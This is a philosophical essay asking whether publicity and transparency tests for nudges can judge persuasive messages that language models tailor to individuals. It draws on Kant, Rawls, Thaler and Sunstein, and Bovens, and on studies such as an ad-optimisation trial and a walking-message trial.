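# Can the transparency and publicity tests for nudges judge persuasive messages that language models tailor to individuals?

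## Nudges, tailored messages and how a language model writes them

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do without removing any options or significantly changing their incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word this meaning in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They call the way options are arranged and presented "choice architecture", and a nudge is one part of it. Someone who lays out a ballot paper is a choice architect, and so is a doctor who describes the available treatments to a patient.

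Thaler and Sunstein open the book with a school cafeteria. Carolyn, an imaginary director of food services, discovers that she can change what pupils eat by rearranging the food, without changing the menu. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban takes an option away. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid, and a pupil who wants french fries can reach past the carrot sticks. Carolyn can't avoid influencing what pupils eat, since the food has to be in some order. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, had already concluded from the same example that some steering is unavoidable, and that steering people towards their own good can be acceptable so long as nobody coerces them. But Carolyn could use her discovery equally well for other ends, and her friends also suggest that she arrange the food to maximise profit, or favour the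 suppliers who pay the largest bribes.

### Why people asked for ethical tests

Governments took up the idea quickly. According to its publisher, *Nudge* has led to more than 400 "nudge units" in governments around the world. The British press used that name for the Cabinet Office's Behavioural Insights Team, and Parliament began to ask what such a team could properly do. Witnesses to the inquiry behind the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Behaviour Change* (2011) were concerned about how much an intervention intrudes into a person's life and how covert it is. Nudges intrude little, since they leave every option open, but the concern about covertness is harder to dismiss because people often do not know that the arrangement of a choice affected them.

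This ignorance can be part of how a nudge works. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2008) observed that the psychological mechanisms "typically work better in the dark". If the school tells pupils that it rearranged the food to improve their diet, the rearrangement may have less effect. Bovens also thought that a pupil who takes a dish because it comes first is not fully in control of the choice, since the pupil would not give the dish's position as a reason for eating it.

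Defenders reply that removing the nudge would not make the pupil any more rational, because some other arrangement would influence the pupil instead. Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, accept this but do not think it settles the matter. They argue that a policy nudge is deliberate, unlike a random layout, and that worries about manipulation and the abuse of power apply only to deliberate influence. If they are right, each nudge has to be judged individually. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee found no set of rules for doing this and told ministers to weigh each measure's benefits against its intrusiveness and lack of openness. Nudge ethics has two more precise proposals. The publicity principle requires a policy's maker to be able and willing to defend it publicly to the people it affects. Token transparency requires that a watchful person be able to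 recognise each instance of the influence.

It is less obvious that a written message can be a nudge. The Lords committee did not count openly persuasive campaigns or the plain provision of information as nudges. Schmidt and Engelen also exclude merely giving reasons, because it does not raise the worries that critics have about nudging. Bovens looks at how a message is worded. An appeal for organ donors can state the percentage of people who have registered or the percentage who have not. The information is the same, but the positive version persuades more people. When a sender chooses a wording for that kind of effect, he writes, the advertisement "has a bit of Nudge in it". On this account, a message can give good reasons and still contain a nudge in how those reasons are selected and phrased.

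### Targeting, tailoring and continuous optimisation

Targeting means choosing who receives a message, while tailoring means changing what the message says, or how it says it, to fit data about the recipient. A clinic that writes only to people over 65 is targeting; if it mentions each person's last appointment, it is also tailoring. Public-health writers often use the words differently. *Strategies for Effective Public Health Communication in a Complex Information Environment* uses "targeting" to include creating messages for a subgroup with shared beliefs or characteristics. That usage combines the choice of audience with the choice of words, although the two raise different ethical questions.

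Tailoring is much older than language models. *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (2008) sorts tailoring methods into personalisation (signalling that the message is meant for this person, for example by using their name), feedback (telling recipients something about themselves) and content matching (fitting the content to what is likely to influence them). Much of this needs only a template. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* reports a trial among more than 3.66 million customers of CVS Pharmacy, an American chain. One of the text messages proposed a day, time and branch for a COVID-19 booster that matched the patient's previous vaccination there. A person wrote the sentence, and software filled in the blanks. The evidence on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive is mixed, according to *Prosocial Persuasion at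 Scale?* (2026).

Continuous optimisation means repeatedly using people's measured responses to change the messages that go out next. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a large example, a model called AdLlama that suggests new wordings to advertisers. Researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner, collected pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their text, and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the better of the pair. They used these pairs to train a second model to score advertising text. They then trained AdLlama, through many rounds of writing and scoring, to produce text that scores highly, with a penalty for length. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those who had AdLlama got click-through rates 6.7 percent higher than those who had a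 model trained only to imitate good advertisements.

The score in this procedure reflects whether people clicked but not why, so a clearer description of the product and a cleverer play on a reader's worries would earn the same reward if they drew the same clicks. More recently, *RELATE* (2026) presents a system that ties the writing even more closely to results. It trains the text generator directly on online performance, including the conversion rate, which is the share of viewers who go on to buy or sign up.

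Optimisation does not require tailoring. AdLlama writes variants of an advertisement, of which an advertiser can run at most five, rather than a separate text for each Facebook user. By contrast, the CVS reminder used fixed wording but included details specific to each patient.

### From personal data to a finished message

A single system can do both. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a 30-day trial of one meant to encourage people to walk more. The trial had only 54 active participants, but the researchers published their prompts, so the steps are unusually easy to follow. Each day they randomly assigned every participant to one of five methods of producing a message. Two used fixed templates, and the other three used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model.

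The process starts with personal data. In this trial, participants filled in a short daily questionnaire and described in their own words what was affecting their mood or exercise. Commercial and political senders have other sources. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article on a framework by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, mentions surveys, the traces people leave online, and conversations with chatbots, in which many users confide.

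The system next needs a profile, a summary of the person's traits that are relevant to persuasion. Song and colleagues used participants' self-reported scores for confidence, responsiveness to other people's encouragement, and "regulatory focus", a scale that runs from avoiding losses to pursuing gains. A sender without a questionnaire has to infer such traits from behaviour, and may get them wrong or correctly infer something the person never chose to reveal.

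The operator then gives the language model instructions, usually in a system prompt, which is standing text that the model receives along with the data on each recipient. The walking trial's prompt listed four techniques: inviting people to monitor their own activity, describing the gains from a walk, describing the losses from skipping one, and comparing people with others in their group. The prompt instructed the model to choose the technique that suited the participant's profile, look for barriers and motivational cues in the participant's own account of the day, and match the length and tone of the message to their writing style. It also forbade assumptions that the data did not support. In a sample input, a participant scores 72 out of 100 for confidence, leans strongly towards gains, and writes that they are stressed but that walking helps.

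The model returned the technique it had selected, an account of how it had made that choice, and the message. The participant read the message and rated how appropriate, relatable or useful it was from 1 to 5. Other operators would count clicks, bookings or sales instead.

In the last step the response alters the instructions for the next message. Song and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with a language model. One put the participant's recent history into the prompt and told the model to change its approach if it noticed signs of low engagement. The other handed the choice of technique to a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks among a few options, observes a reward, and drifts towards the options that have paid off while still sometimes trying the rest. On day $t$ it chose the technique

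$$A_t = \arg\max_{a}\left(X_t^\top \beta + D(a)^\top \gamma\right)$$

where $X_t$ holds the participant's scores, $\beta$ the weight of each score, $D(a)$ marks which technique is under consideration, and $\gamma$ holds the estimated appeal of each technique. The algorithm draws $\beta$ and $\gamma$ at random from the range of values that the ratings so far make plausible, which gives less-tried techniques a chance. It then passes its choice to the language model with an order not to switch.

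The term $X_t^\top \beta$ has the same value for all four techniques, so it cannot affect which one the algorithm chooses on a given day. In this formula, a participant's scores help the algorithm interpret ratings, but they do not match a technique to the person. Almost all the tailoring to the individual happens when the language model writes the message.

An operator can use earlier readers' responses to change what later readers see. A cruder way is to rewrite the prompt by hand, and a more thorough way is to retrain the model, as Meta did.

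### What changes when every recipient gets a new text

Before language models, large campaigns used a small number of texts. *A guide to megastudies* describes one of the biggest, a trial of flu-vaccine reminders with Walmart Pharmacy in autumn 2020. Twenty-eight teams of scientists designed 22 conditions, and the organisers divided nearly 700,000 patients among these and a group that received no message, with about 30,000 people in each. The organisers could measure how well each version worked, and anyone judging the campaign could have read all the messages in a few minutes.

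Song and colleagues describe the move to generated text as a change from a finite set of options to an infinite set of messages. They found that this made the usual ways of evaluating a bandit hard to apply, because each message is a separate piece of language. A text with only one reader has no average response. An operator can compare techniques, prompts or groups of similar messages, but has no earlier results for the exact words that a particular person read.

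Authorship also changes, because a person still sets the goal and writes the instructions, but the model chooses the wording and often the argument. Song and colleagues treat that step as a black box. Their system prompted the model to explain its decisions, but an explanation that a model writes on request does not directly show how it produced the message.

A template is also limited to the facts for which somebody has left a blank, whereas a language model can take in a paragraph about a bad week and build the message around it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes a broad shift from selecting and presenting human-written content to generating tailored messages at scale. Lower costs make that scale possible, since work that once took a skilled writer a good deal of time is now cheap and fairly quick. Teeny speaks of "the industrialization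 of influence", though he also told Kellogg Insight in May 2026 that AI was for the time being more useful for targeting advertisements than for personalising messages. The technology can readily write a separate message for each person, but ordinary advertising has not yet fully adopted the practice.

### An invented example: the flu-vaccine reminder

The following case is invented but close to existing practice. In Denmark, researchers have sent digital flu-vaccine messages by default, without separate consent, and found that patients with cardiovascular disease responded more strongly than others. *Know Thy Patient, Know Thy Nudge*, a commentary on those trials, suggests that, given such differences, text messages could address the characteristics of individual patients.

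Suppose a public health agency wants more people to get vaccinated against flu. It has records of appointments, of who opened last year's reminders, and of the questions people typed into its website. A system uses these records to infer what is likely to matter to each person. The agency instructs a language model to encourage vaccination, to use only facts from an approved list, and to choose and phrase those facts to suit each person. No official reads the messages before they go out. The system counts bookings, and the agency adjusts its instructions every week.

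The system infers that one recipient, a parent, is anxious. Her message says that flu spreads quickly among young children and that her own vaccination helps protect her child. Another recipient is self-employed. His message says that flu can keep a healthy adult off work for a week and that the nearest clinic opens at seven in the morning. Both messages are true and carry the agency's name. Neither mentions a profile, and neither recipient sees the other's message.

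The same system would work for senders with other aims, much as Carolyn's shelves would. Suppose a company uses it to sell air purifiers, and a political campaign uses it to win votes for a candidate whose programme contains both promises below.

| Sender | What the parent reads about | What the self-employed recipient reads about | What the system counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency | Protecting a child from flu | Working days lost to flu | Vaccinations booked |
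| Seller of air purifiers | Cleaner air in a child's bedroom | Cleaner air in a home workroom | Purchases |
| Political campaign | A promise of more school nurses | A promise of simpler tax forms | Pledges of support |

None of these senders currently tells recipients how their message was produced. With identity disclosure, recipients would learn that an AI wrote the message or is speaking with them. With intent disclosure, they would learn what the system is trying to make them believe or do, and by what method. With tailoring disclosure, they would learn that the sender fitted the message to them, and from what data.

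## What the publicity and transparency tests require

The publicity principle is a requirement on the sender, while token transparency depends on what the recipient can recognise. Philosophers have stated each requirement in several ways, and a cafeteria layout that passes one version can fail another.

### Kant's test and Rawls's condition

The idea behind the publicity principle goes back to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), in which Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle on which someone acts, is "incompatible with publicity". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, the test applies to the maxim, not to the action itself or the person's actual motives. A maxim that fails is unjust, but one that passes may still be unjust for another reason. The test is also hypothetical, since the maxim must be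 able to survive publication but nobody has to publish it.

One of Kant's examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small neighbour whose land divides the large state's territory. If the large state announced the principle it was acting on, small states would unite against it in advance and rival powers would compete for the same land. The announcement would defeat the plan, and Kant took this as a sign that the plan was unjust.

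The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as hard to accept as a general rule. A state so strong that nobody would dare to intervene could safely announce the same maxim, but that would not make the annexation just. Police officers cannot announce the date of a raid on a local mafia, even though the raid may be just. They can, however, safely announce the more general maxim that they carry out unannounced raids. But Kant gave no rule for how general a maxim should be, and almost anything can be announced safely if it is described vaguely enough. The legal philosopher David Luban suggested, as a partial repair, that defeat by publicity should count against a plan only when people would have morally good grounds for the reaction that defeats it.

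The cafeteria example raises the same difficulty. Carolyn, the imaginary director of food services, could publish the maxim "display food so that pupils eat better" without defeating it. "Put the fruit first, because pupils will take it without knowing why" is harder to publish, since pupils who read it might start to pay attention. Kant's test gives no reason to prefer one description to the other. Luban's repair does not help much either, because it requires first deciding whether pupils had good grounds for objecting to the display, which the test was supposed to settle.

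Some philosophers have denied that publicity is a test of whether an act is right. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that an act could be right if someone did it in secret and wrong if they did it openly. He gave the example of lying. An occasional lie might do some good, but people who openly approved of such lies would soon tell too many. A defender of unannounced nudges could similarly argue that a nudge is acceptable partly because few people know about it.

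The philosopher John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice, the standards by which people judge the basic institutions of their society. Such principles must still work when everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does too. People must be able to tell what the principles require of them, using information they can actually get. They must also be able to check whether others are broadly complying. For example, people can see whether the streets are clean without watching everyone who might drop litter. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought this condition too strict. During the Second World War, people in Britain expected one another to "do their bit", and Cohen saw nothing wrong with that principle even though nobody could say exactly how much sacrifice it required or who had made it.

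Rawls's publicity condition requires knowledge that people actually share, whereas Kant's test is a thought experiment. Rawls's condition also applies to general principles and not directly to decisions such as where a school puts the fruit in its cafeteria.

### The publicity principle for nudges

Thaler and Sunstein take the name of their publicity principle from Rawls. In its simplest form, it rules out any policy that a government would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. The principle is closer to Kant than to Rawls, because the government must be able to defend the policy publicly but does not have to do so. Kant, however, seems to have had an ideally rational public in mind rather than a government's actual citizens.

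Thaler and Sunstein give two grounds for the publicity principle. The first is practical, since a government that adopts a policy it could not defend in public risks embarrassment or worse if the policy comes to light. They suggest that those who took part in or approved the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib might have benefited from applying the principle. The second ground, which they consider more important, is respect for citizens. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, quote the passage in which Thaler and Sunstein compare such a government to a liar. Both treat people as means, in the government's case by using its citizens as tools for its own manipulation.

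When a sender is confident that nobody will ever find out, the risk of embarrassment gives little reason to hold back, but the duty of respect is unaffected. Thaler and Sunstein recommend the publicity principle to the private sector as well as to governments. Under this principle, Carolyn's motives matter a good deal, because she could tell parents that she put the fruit first for their children's health, but she could hardly tell them that she had sold the best position to the supplier who paid the largest bribe.

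Being ready to explain oneself is a modest requirement, and Thaler and Sunstein sometimes go further. They write that a government that makes organ donation the default should not be secretive about this, and that officials who choose their wording for its effect "should be happy to reveal both their methods and their motives". Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, two philosophers who criticised the book, wanted governments to actually inform people of efforts to shape their choices, even if the efforts then worked less well. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, call the original principle "hypothetical disclosure" and the stricter demand "actual disclosure". They also quote a later book in which Sunstein moved towards the stricter view, writing that governments should, where feasible, open their nudges to public scrutiny in advance.

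### The problem of subliminal advertising

Even actual disclosure is not always enough. Subliminal advertising uses words or images that appear too briefly for anyone to notice. Thaler and Sunstein think it conflicts with the publicity principle because it influences people without informing them. A government seems to answer that objection if it announces beforehand that it will use the technique, but Hansen and Jespersen point out that Thaler and Sunstein still reject it because such manipulation is "invisible and thus impossible to monitor". This amounts to a second test, which a government cannot meet just by being willing to defend what it does.

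Bovens saw that the second test might also rule out the cafeteria's food display. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that subliminal images can change what people want. A government trying to reduce obesity tells the public that it will use methods of this kind, then splices subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme popular with a group of people who eat badly. A school could also announce that it uses food displays to improve its pupils' diet. If announcing the method does not justify the pictures, it is not obvious why it should justify the display.

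He answers by distinguishing two kinds of openness. The government and the school both have type transparency, because each has told people what kind of influence to expect. Only the school also has token transparency, because a pupil can look along the counter and recognise that somebody has arranged the food in a certain way, whereas a viewer cannot detect a particular subliminal image without special equipment.

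Bovens requires only in-principle token transparency, which means that a watchful person must be able to identify the intention behind the arrangement of the food, even if most customers never think about it. A stricter test would require every customer to actually recognise the arrangement. To achieve this, Bovens imagines a billboard beside the food, explaining that people tend to take what comes first, that many customers are trying to lose weight, and that the staff have put the healthier snacks first to help them. He does not require such a notice because he expects it to weaken the nudge, an expectation that researchers have since tested.

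Bovens has two reasons for insisting on that much. The first is to keep control over the government, since a watchful person who thinks that officials have exceeded their mandate can alert others. Voters who authorised subliminal images could not check for themselves how they were used, and could only hope that the government did not add advertisements for itself before the next election. Bovens accepts that experts with the right equipment would keep watch on the public's behalf. But his second reason is to protect minorities. A majority may vote for a government that nudges, and he thinks that people who do not want to be influenced in this way should be able to unmask each nudge for themselves.

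The counter and the screen differ less than they first appear to, because a pupil can see that the fruit comes first without seeing why. De Marco and Douglas separate three facts that a person might discover: one about the environment (the healthy food is at eye level), one about its effect (the position of food influences what people take) and one about the nudger (someone put it there for that reason). Anyone in the queue can see where the food is. Realising that its position matters takes some knowledge of psychology, and concluding that the position is deliberate takes a guess about somebody's intentions, since the food has to be in some order anyway. Bovens's watchful person must discover all three facts, and De Marco and Douglas suspect that most people who encounter a nudge could not easily do so.

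### Four kinds of nudge

Hansen and Jespersen think that publicity is too weak a test and strict visibility too strong. Publicity is too weak because a thoroughly paternalistic government might be able and willing to defend its policies, and because announcing subliminal advertising in advance does not make it acceptable. Strict visibility is too strong because many ordinary nudges are also hard to see, so they would be unacceptable too if invisibility were what made subliminal images unacceptable. For example, diners seldom notice that a cafeteria has changed to smaller plates. On Lake Shore Drive in Chicago, stripes painted across the road before a dangerous curve make drivers feel that they are speeding up, and few realise why.

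They add that strict visibility leaves choice architects with no acceptable option. A cafeteria manager who knows that every layout influences her customers can ignore that knowledge and neglect their welfare, or use it and break the rule. The dilemma is slightly weaker than they suggest, because she could use her knowledge and also put up a billboard like the one Bovens describes. She would then have to accept whatever effect the billboard had on the nudge.

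Under their own, more exact criterion, a nudge is transparent if the person it affects could reasonably be expected to work out, from encountering it, both the intention behind it and how it works. Painted footprints leading to a litter bin meet this standard, since anyone who sees them can tell what they are for. Pelle Hansen (2017) later revised the definition so that people must also be able to infer who is responsible. He noted that whether a nudge is transparent can vary with the competence of the people concerned, which makes transparency an empirical matter. For example, a behavioural economist may understand the purpose of a layout when a ten-year-old does not.

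Hansen and Jespersen combine this criterion with a distinction from psychology between automatic thinking, which is fast and effortless, and reflective thinking, which is slow and deliberate. In their view, every nudge works on automatic thinking. Some nudges change only automatic behaviour, such as finishing whatever is on the plate, while others also influence a deliberate choice. Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of nudge, and the people who use nudges have different obligations for each kind.

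| What the nudge changes | Can the person work out its intention and means? | Example | What the choice architect owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deliberate choice | Yes | "Look right" painted on London streets | Responsibility for a mild disturbance |
| Automatic behaviour | Yes | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane | Readiness to defend the nudge publicly, and an easy way to complain |
| Automatic behaviour | No | Smaller plates, or a rearranged cafeteria | Active disclosure of aims and methods, democratic backing and possibly general consent |
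| A deliberate choice | No | Describing medical risks so that patients favour one treatment | Each person's explicit consent to the particular nudge |

In this scheme, the publicity principle is the right rule only for nudges that people can see through but cannot easily avoid. For example, road planners in Philadelphia painted illusions of speed bumps along a half-mile of road, and a month later the average speed had fallen from 38 to 23 miles per hour. Drivers understood the trick as soon as they had passed over it, but they had already braked. Hansen and Jespersen also hold the planners responsible for side effects, for instance if local drivers learn to ignore real speed bumps.

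The strictest rule applies to hidden influences on deliberate choices, because people are held responsible for those choices. A patient whose doctor steers her towards a treatment by carefully wording its risks will regard the decision as her own, and so will everyone else. Hansen and Jespersen consider such influence manipulation and think policymakers should generally avoid it unless the individual has agreed to it. A general announcement is not enough, because people are usually responsible for particular actions and not just for types of action. Hansen and Jespersen allow a possible exception for enforcing important, democratically made laws when breaking them may directly harm others.

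Bovens thus classifies the cafeteria in the opposite way from Hansen and Jespersen, although they agree about how the shelves are arranged and how little most customers notice. Bovens considers what a person on the lookout could discover, whereas Hansen and Jespersen consider what an ordinary person in the queue would notice. The choice between these standards matters even more for wording. Hansen and Jespersen concede that "very cautious or suspicious people" may notice when someone has framed a risk to influence them. That might satisfy Bovens, but Hansen and Jespersen place such framing among the nudges that need individual consent.

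### Who counts as watchful

Bovens does not say how much a watchful person has to know, or how hard they have to look. Andreas Schmidt later proposed that the person should be able to detect a nudge and grasp its purpose with "not unreasonable effort and understanding". Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, think this still leaves watchfulness unexplained. They describe it as a disposition between being oblivious to nudges and being fully aware of them, and they consider several accounts of how watchful people need to be.

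The least demanding account takes people as they are and allows only nudges that an average person would spot. Ivanković and Engelen reject it because it would rule out many useful nudges, including the cafeteria nudge, which they regard as hidden from most people. The most demanding account would have everyone train until they could spot nearly every nudge around them. That would be exhausting, and it might not work, since there is some evidence that careful thinkers remain susceptible to framing. It would also remove one of the advantages of nudges. People have limited attention, and they may be glad to let a well-designed environment guide what they eat for lunch so that they can think about more important things.

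A few experts could also watch for nudges and warn everybody else. Ivanković and Engelen see a place for such experts but do not want citizens to depend on them entirely, because experts might competently expose hundreds of nudges and still leave the public unable to keep up. They prefer what they call a democratic conception, in which ordinary people can become more alert when a nudge pushes them in a direction they dislike and can otherwise relax.

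This depends on four background conditions. People need a basic education in how choice architecture affects them. Governments must publish a register of the nudges they use, which citizens can consult much like a database of laws. The public must debate the aims of those nudges. And enough knowledgeable people must be looking out for undeclared nudges. A parent who disliked the school's display could then look it up, find out its purpose and argue against it.

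Ivanković and Engelen think that type transparency comes close to in-principle token transparency when there is a detailed register, because someone who has read about a technique can recognise it when they meet it. But the register has to describe techniques precisely, and the techniques have to take "fairly stable manifestations in public life" and be few enough for people to follow. Whether a nudge is acceptable therefore depends partly on the society around it, so the same counter could be acceptable in a town with a register and a lively local debate but not in a town with neither.

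Ivanković and Engelen also consider when a person becomes aware of a nudge. A nudge is transparent beforehand if people can notice it in time to avoid it, and transparent afterwards if they understand it only once it has worked, as with a fake pothole painted on the road. Experience can make a nudge of the second kind transparent beforehand, because a driver who has braked for a fake pothole may not brake for it again. They doubt that learning from experience is enough for weighty decisions such as buying a house, where being fooled even once may be too much.

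### Resisting a nudge without noticing it

Ivanković and Engelen value watchfulness largely because they think it helps people resist nudges, and they refuse to endorse any nudge that people cannot resist. Many writers connect transparency and resistance in this way. De Marco and Douglas reconstruct the reasoning as a chain of requirements: a nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist, which requires that the person can easily become aware of it, which in turn requires that it is transparent. So a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent. De Marco and Douglas themselves deny that resistance requires awareness.

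Their counterexample is set in another cafeteria, at a company whose chief executive, Giovanni, wants his staff to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks. He has the snacks placed at eye level and doesn't tell the staff why. Jacob, who works there, has avoided unhealthy food for years because he wants an athletic body. He sees the snacks, looks for something healthier and takes that. He doesn't know that the position of food can influence people or that Giovanni chose where the snacks went, and he could not easily have found out. De Marco and Douglas argue that he still resisted the nudge without difficulty.

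One might object that the snacks never tempted Jacob, so he had nothing to resist. The example of Liliana addresses this objection, because she is on a diet and the display does tempt her. She reminds herself why she is dieting, reflects that one exception will make the next one easier, and leaves the snacks where they are. She knows no more about Giovanni's plan than Jacob does.

A harder objection to answer is that Liliana resists her own temptation, not the nudge. On this view, resisting a nudge means intending to act against it, which requires knowing that the nudge is there. De Marco and Douglas agree that this is one way to resist, but not the only way. If it were, they argue, resistibility would lose most of its moral importance. For example, a customer who doesn't know that a display slightly favours healthy food might effortlessly take the cake she always takes. On the strict definition,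 she could not have resisted the display, and this would be a strong reason against it. De Marco and Douglas find that hard to believe.

They also doubt that transparency reliably makes resistance easier. An employer might enrol its staff in a pension scheme by default and explain that it did so to increase their savings. Some employees would take the explanation as a recommendation from people who know more about pensions than they do, and would become less inclined to opt out.

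The argument is convincing for people like Jacob and Liliana, who already know what they want to eat. It is less convincing for someone who has no settled view to weigh against the display's influence. De Marco and Douglas also consider only one nudge and one person at a time, and they leave open whether there are other reasons for transparency. Bovens's two reasons do not depend on resistance in quite the same way. If Jacob doesn't know about the plan, he can still keep to his diet, but he cannot complain about Giovanni or warn his colleagues.

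### The tests side by side

The table below lists the different versions of the tests. A demand is hypothetical if it requires only that people could find something out or that a sender could defend it, and actual if it requires that people know it or that someone tells them. The last column applies every test to the same case, in which Carolyn has put the fruit first for the sake of the pupils' health and has told no one.

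| Test | Who must be able to know | What they must be able to know | When | Hypothetical or actual | Carolyn's cafeteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's publicity test | An ideally rational public, on the usual reading | The maxim behind the action | At no particular time | Hypothetical | Passes if the maxim is "help pupils eat better"; doubtful if it includes "without their noticing" |
| Rawls's publicity condition | Everyone in the society, each knowing that the others know | The principles of justice, and broadly whether people comply | For as long as the principles apply | Actual | No direct verdict, because a food display is not a principle of justice |
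| Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle | The people the policy affects | The policy and the grounds for it | Whenever someone demands a defence | Hypothetical | Passes, since she could defend it to pupils and parents |
| Type transparency | The public | The general kind of influence in use | Before or during its use | Actual | Fails until she announces that the school uses food displays in this way |
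| Full token transparency | Every pupil | That this display is a nudge | At the moment of choice | Actual | Fails without something like a billboard |
| In-principle token transparency (Bovens) | Anyone who is watchful | This nudge and the intention behind it | At the moment of choice | Hypothetical | Passes, if a watchful pupil could infer her intention |
| Hansen and Jespersen's criterion | The ordinary person it affects | The intention and the means | During the nudge or as a direct result of it | Hypothetical | Not transparent, so she owes pupils active disclosure |
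| Democratic watchfulness (Ivanković and Engelen) | Citizens with a basic education in nudges, helped by experts | The technique and its aim | Beforehand, through a register, or when the nudge conflicts with their goals | Actual for the register and debate, hypothetical for noticing each nudge | Fails until the school registers the display and its aim has been through public debate |

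## The tests applied to a single tailored message

The parent in the flu example can see that the health agency wants her to get vaccinated to protect her child. She cannot tell from the text that a system inferred she is anxious, partly from questions she typed into the agency's website. She also cannot tell that a self-employed man read a message about lost working days instead.

How much this matters depends on the test. The publicity principle is the easiest to satisfy, because the agency only has to be ready to defend its method. How easy that is depends on how generally the agency describes the method, which is the same difficulty Kant faces over how general a maxim should be. "We tell people the facts about flu that matter most to them" is much easier to defend in public than "We look for signs of worry in what people type, and we write to the worry", though both describe the same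 system. The agency would need to publish one notice on its website for type transparency, and add a line to every message for full token transparency.

Hansen and Jespersen are stricter. An ordinary reader could work out the intention behind the tailored message but not the means it uses, and the message bears on a deliberate choice. If the message is a nudge at all, it is the kind for which they want each person's explicit consent.

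In-principle token transparency is harder to apply. Bovens asks whether a watchful person could identify the intention behind a nudge. A pupil who identifies Carolyn's intention learns why the fruit is where it is. The equivalent for the parent would be to learn why she received this argument and not another one. She can easily see that the agency wants her vaccinated, but even the most watchful reader has almost no evidence of why she was sent that particular argument.

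### Why one message cannot show its own tailoring

Let $x$ be the data that the agency holds about a recipient, and $f$ the procedure that turns those data into a message. The parent receives $f(x_1)$. If the agency tailors its messages, then $f(x_2) \neq f(x_1)$ for some other recipient. In an ordinary leaflet campaign, $f$ gives every recipient the same text. Both procedures can produce exactly the words on the parent's screen, and she sees only one output, so she cannot tell which procedure the agency used by reading the message closely.

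Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, similarly argues that nobody can tell whether a sentence is manipulative without knowing how the speaker came to say it. For example, "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of a harmless conversation. Klenk therefore doubts that software could reliably detect manipulation from the text alone.

Carolyn's counter differs from the agency's message in two ways. A pupil who looks at the fruit can also see the french fries behind it, but the parent can't see the facts that the agency left out of the message. All the pupils also use the same counter, so one pupil can check what another has noticed. If Carolyn gave each pupil a private counter, arranged according to that pupil's past lunches, her cafeteria would have the same problem as the agency's message.

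Recipients can detect some tailoring. The CVS reminder named the branch where customers were last vaccinated, so they could see that the pharmacy had looked it up. A sentence is better evidence that the sender wrote it for one person the less likely it is to appear in a mailing to everybody. But customers can't tell from such a detail whether the sender also chose the argument to suit them. In the flu example, the agency's list of approved facts makes tailoring harder to detect, because any of those facts could appear in a leaflet for everybody.

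### What a watchful recipient could still do

If the parent and the self-employed man compared their texts, they would see that the agency sends different texts to different people, but they would not know why. The agency might have assigned the texts at random, as Song and colleagues assigned their methods of writing messages, or it might have written one text for households with children and another for everyone else. The two of them differ in work, family and temperament, and they could not tell from one pair of messages which of these differences the system used. To find out, they would need many messages and a lot of information about the people who received them.

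Where the law allows, she could request the data that an organisation holds about her. The reply might list her appointments, the reminders she opened and the questions she typed, and perhaps the label "anxious". It would probably not explain why the label was useful, which depends on how thousands of other people with similar records responded. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, quote the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's point that the commercial value of such data lies largely in the aggregate, which "person-by-person disclosure" does not necessarily reveal.

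More simply, she could read the agency's general advice on flu to find the facts that her message left out. This would not tell her whether anyone had tailored the message, but it would undo much of the effect of the selection. She would be like the office worker in Jacob, De Marco and Douglas's example, who resists a snack display without knowing that anyone planned it.

These steps fall short of what Bovens asked for, because the parent cannot unmask her own message by herself. She would need to see other people's phones to compare messages, and she will probably have decided about the vaccine before a data request is answered. A group of curious recipients could still expose an agency that had exceeded its mandate.

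### Giving reasons or nudging

This assumes that the message is a nudge, and Bovens gives some grounds for denying that it is. He distinguishes nudges from much social advertising, such as campaigns about drugs or domestic violence. When an advertisement informs people of a reason to change what they do, he writes, the intended effect is a fully autonomous decision. He thinks the same of an advertisement that only makes people's existing reasons more salient. The message to the parent informs her of a reason if she didn't know that her own vaccination helps protect her child, and makes an existing reason more salient if she did. If it does nothing more, the tests for nudges do not apply to it.

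Bovens also mentions Alice Obrecht's suggestion that a nudge has to affect the actual choice situation. A picture of cancerous lungs would then be a nudge on a cigarette packet but not on a billboard. By that rule, a flu reminder on a poster is not a nudge, but one with a booking button under the text probably is.

However, somebody or something still selected the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that even a nudge that only informs might be manipulative in its choice of information. For example, nutrition labels may lead people to choose food for their health and not for its taste. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, describes persuasion as giving people facts and reasons "in a sufficiently fair and neutral way". He thinks a charge of manipulation can be reasonable when someone fixes people's attention on one true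 aspect of a situation. His example is compulsory labels on genetically modified food, which opponents see as a way to arouse concern without an objective reason. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, think there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation when facts are used selectively.

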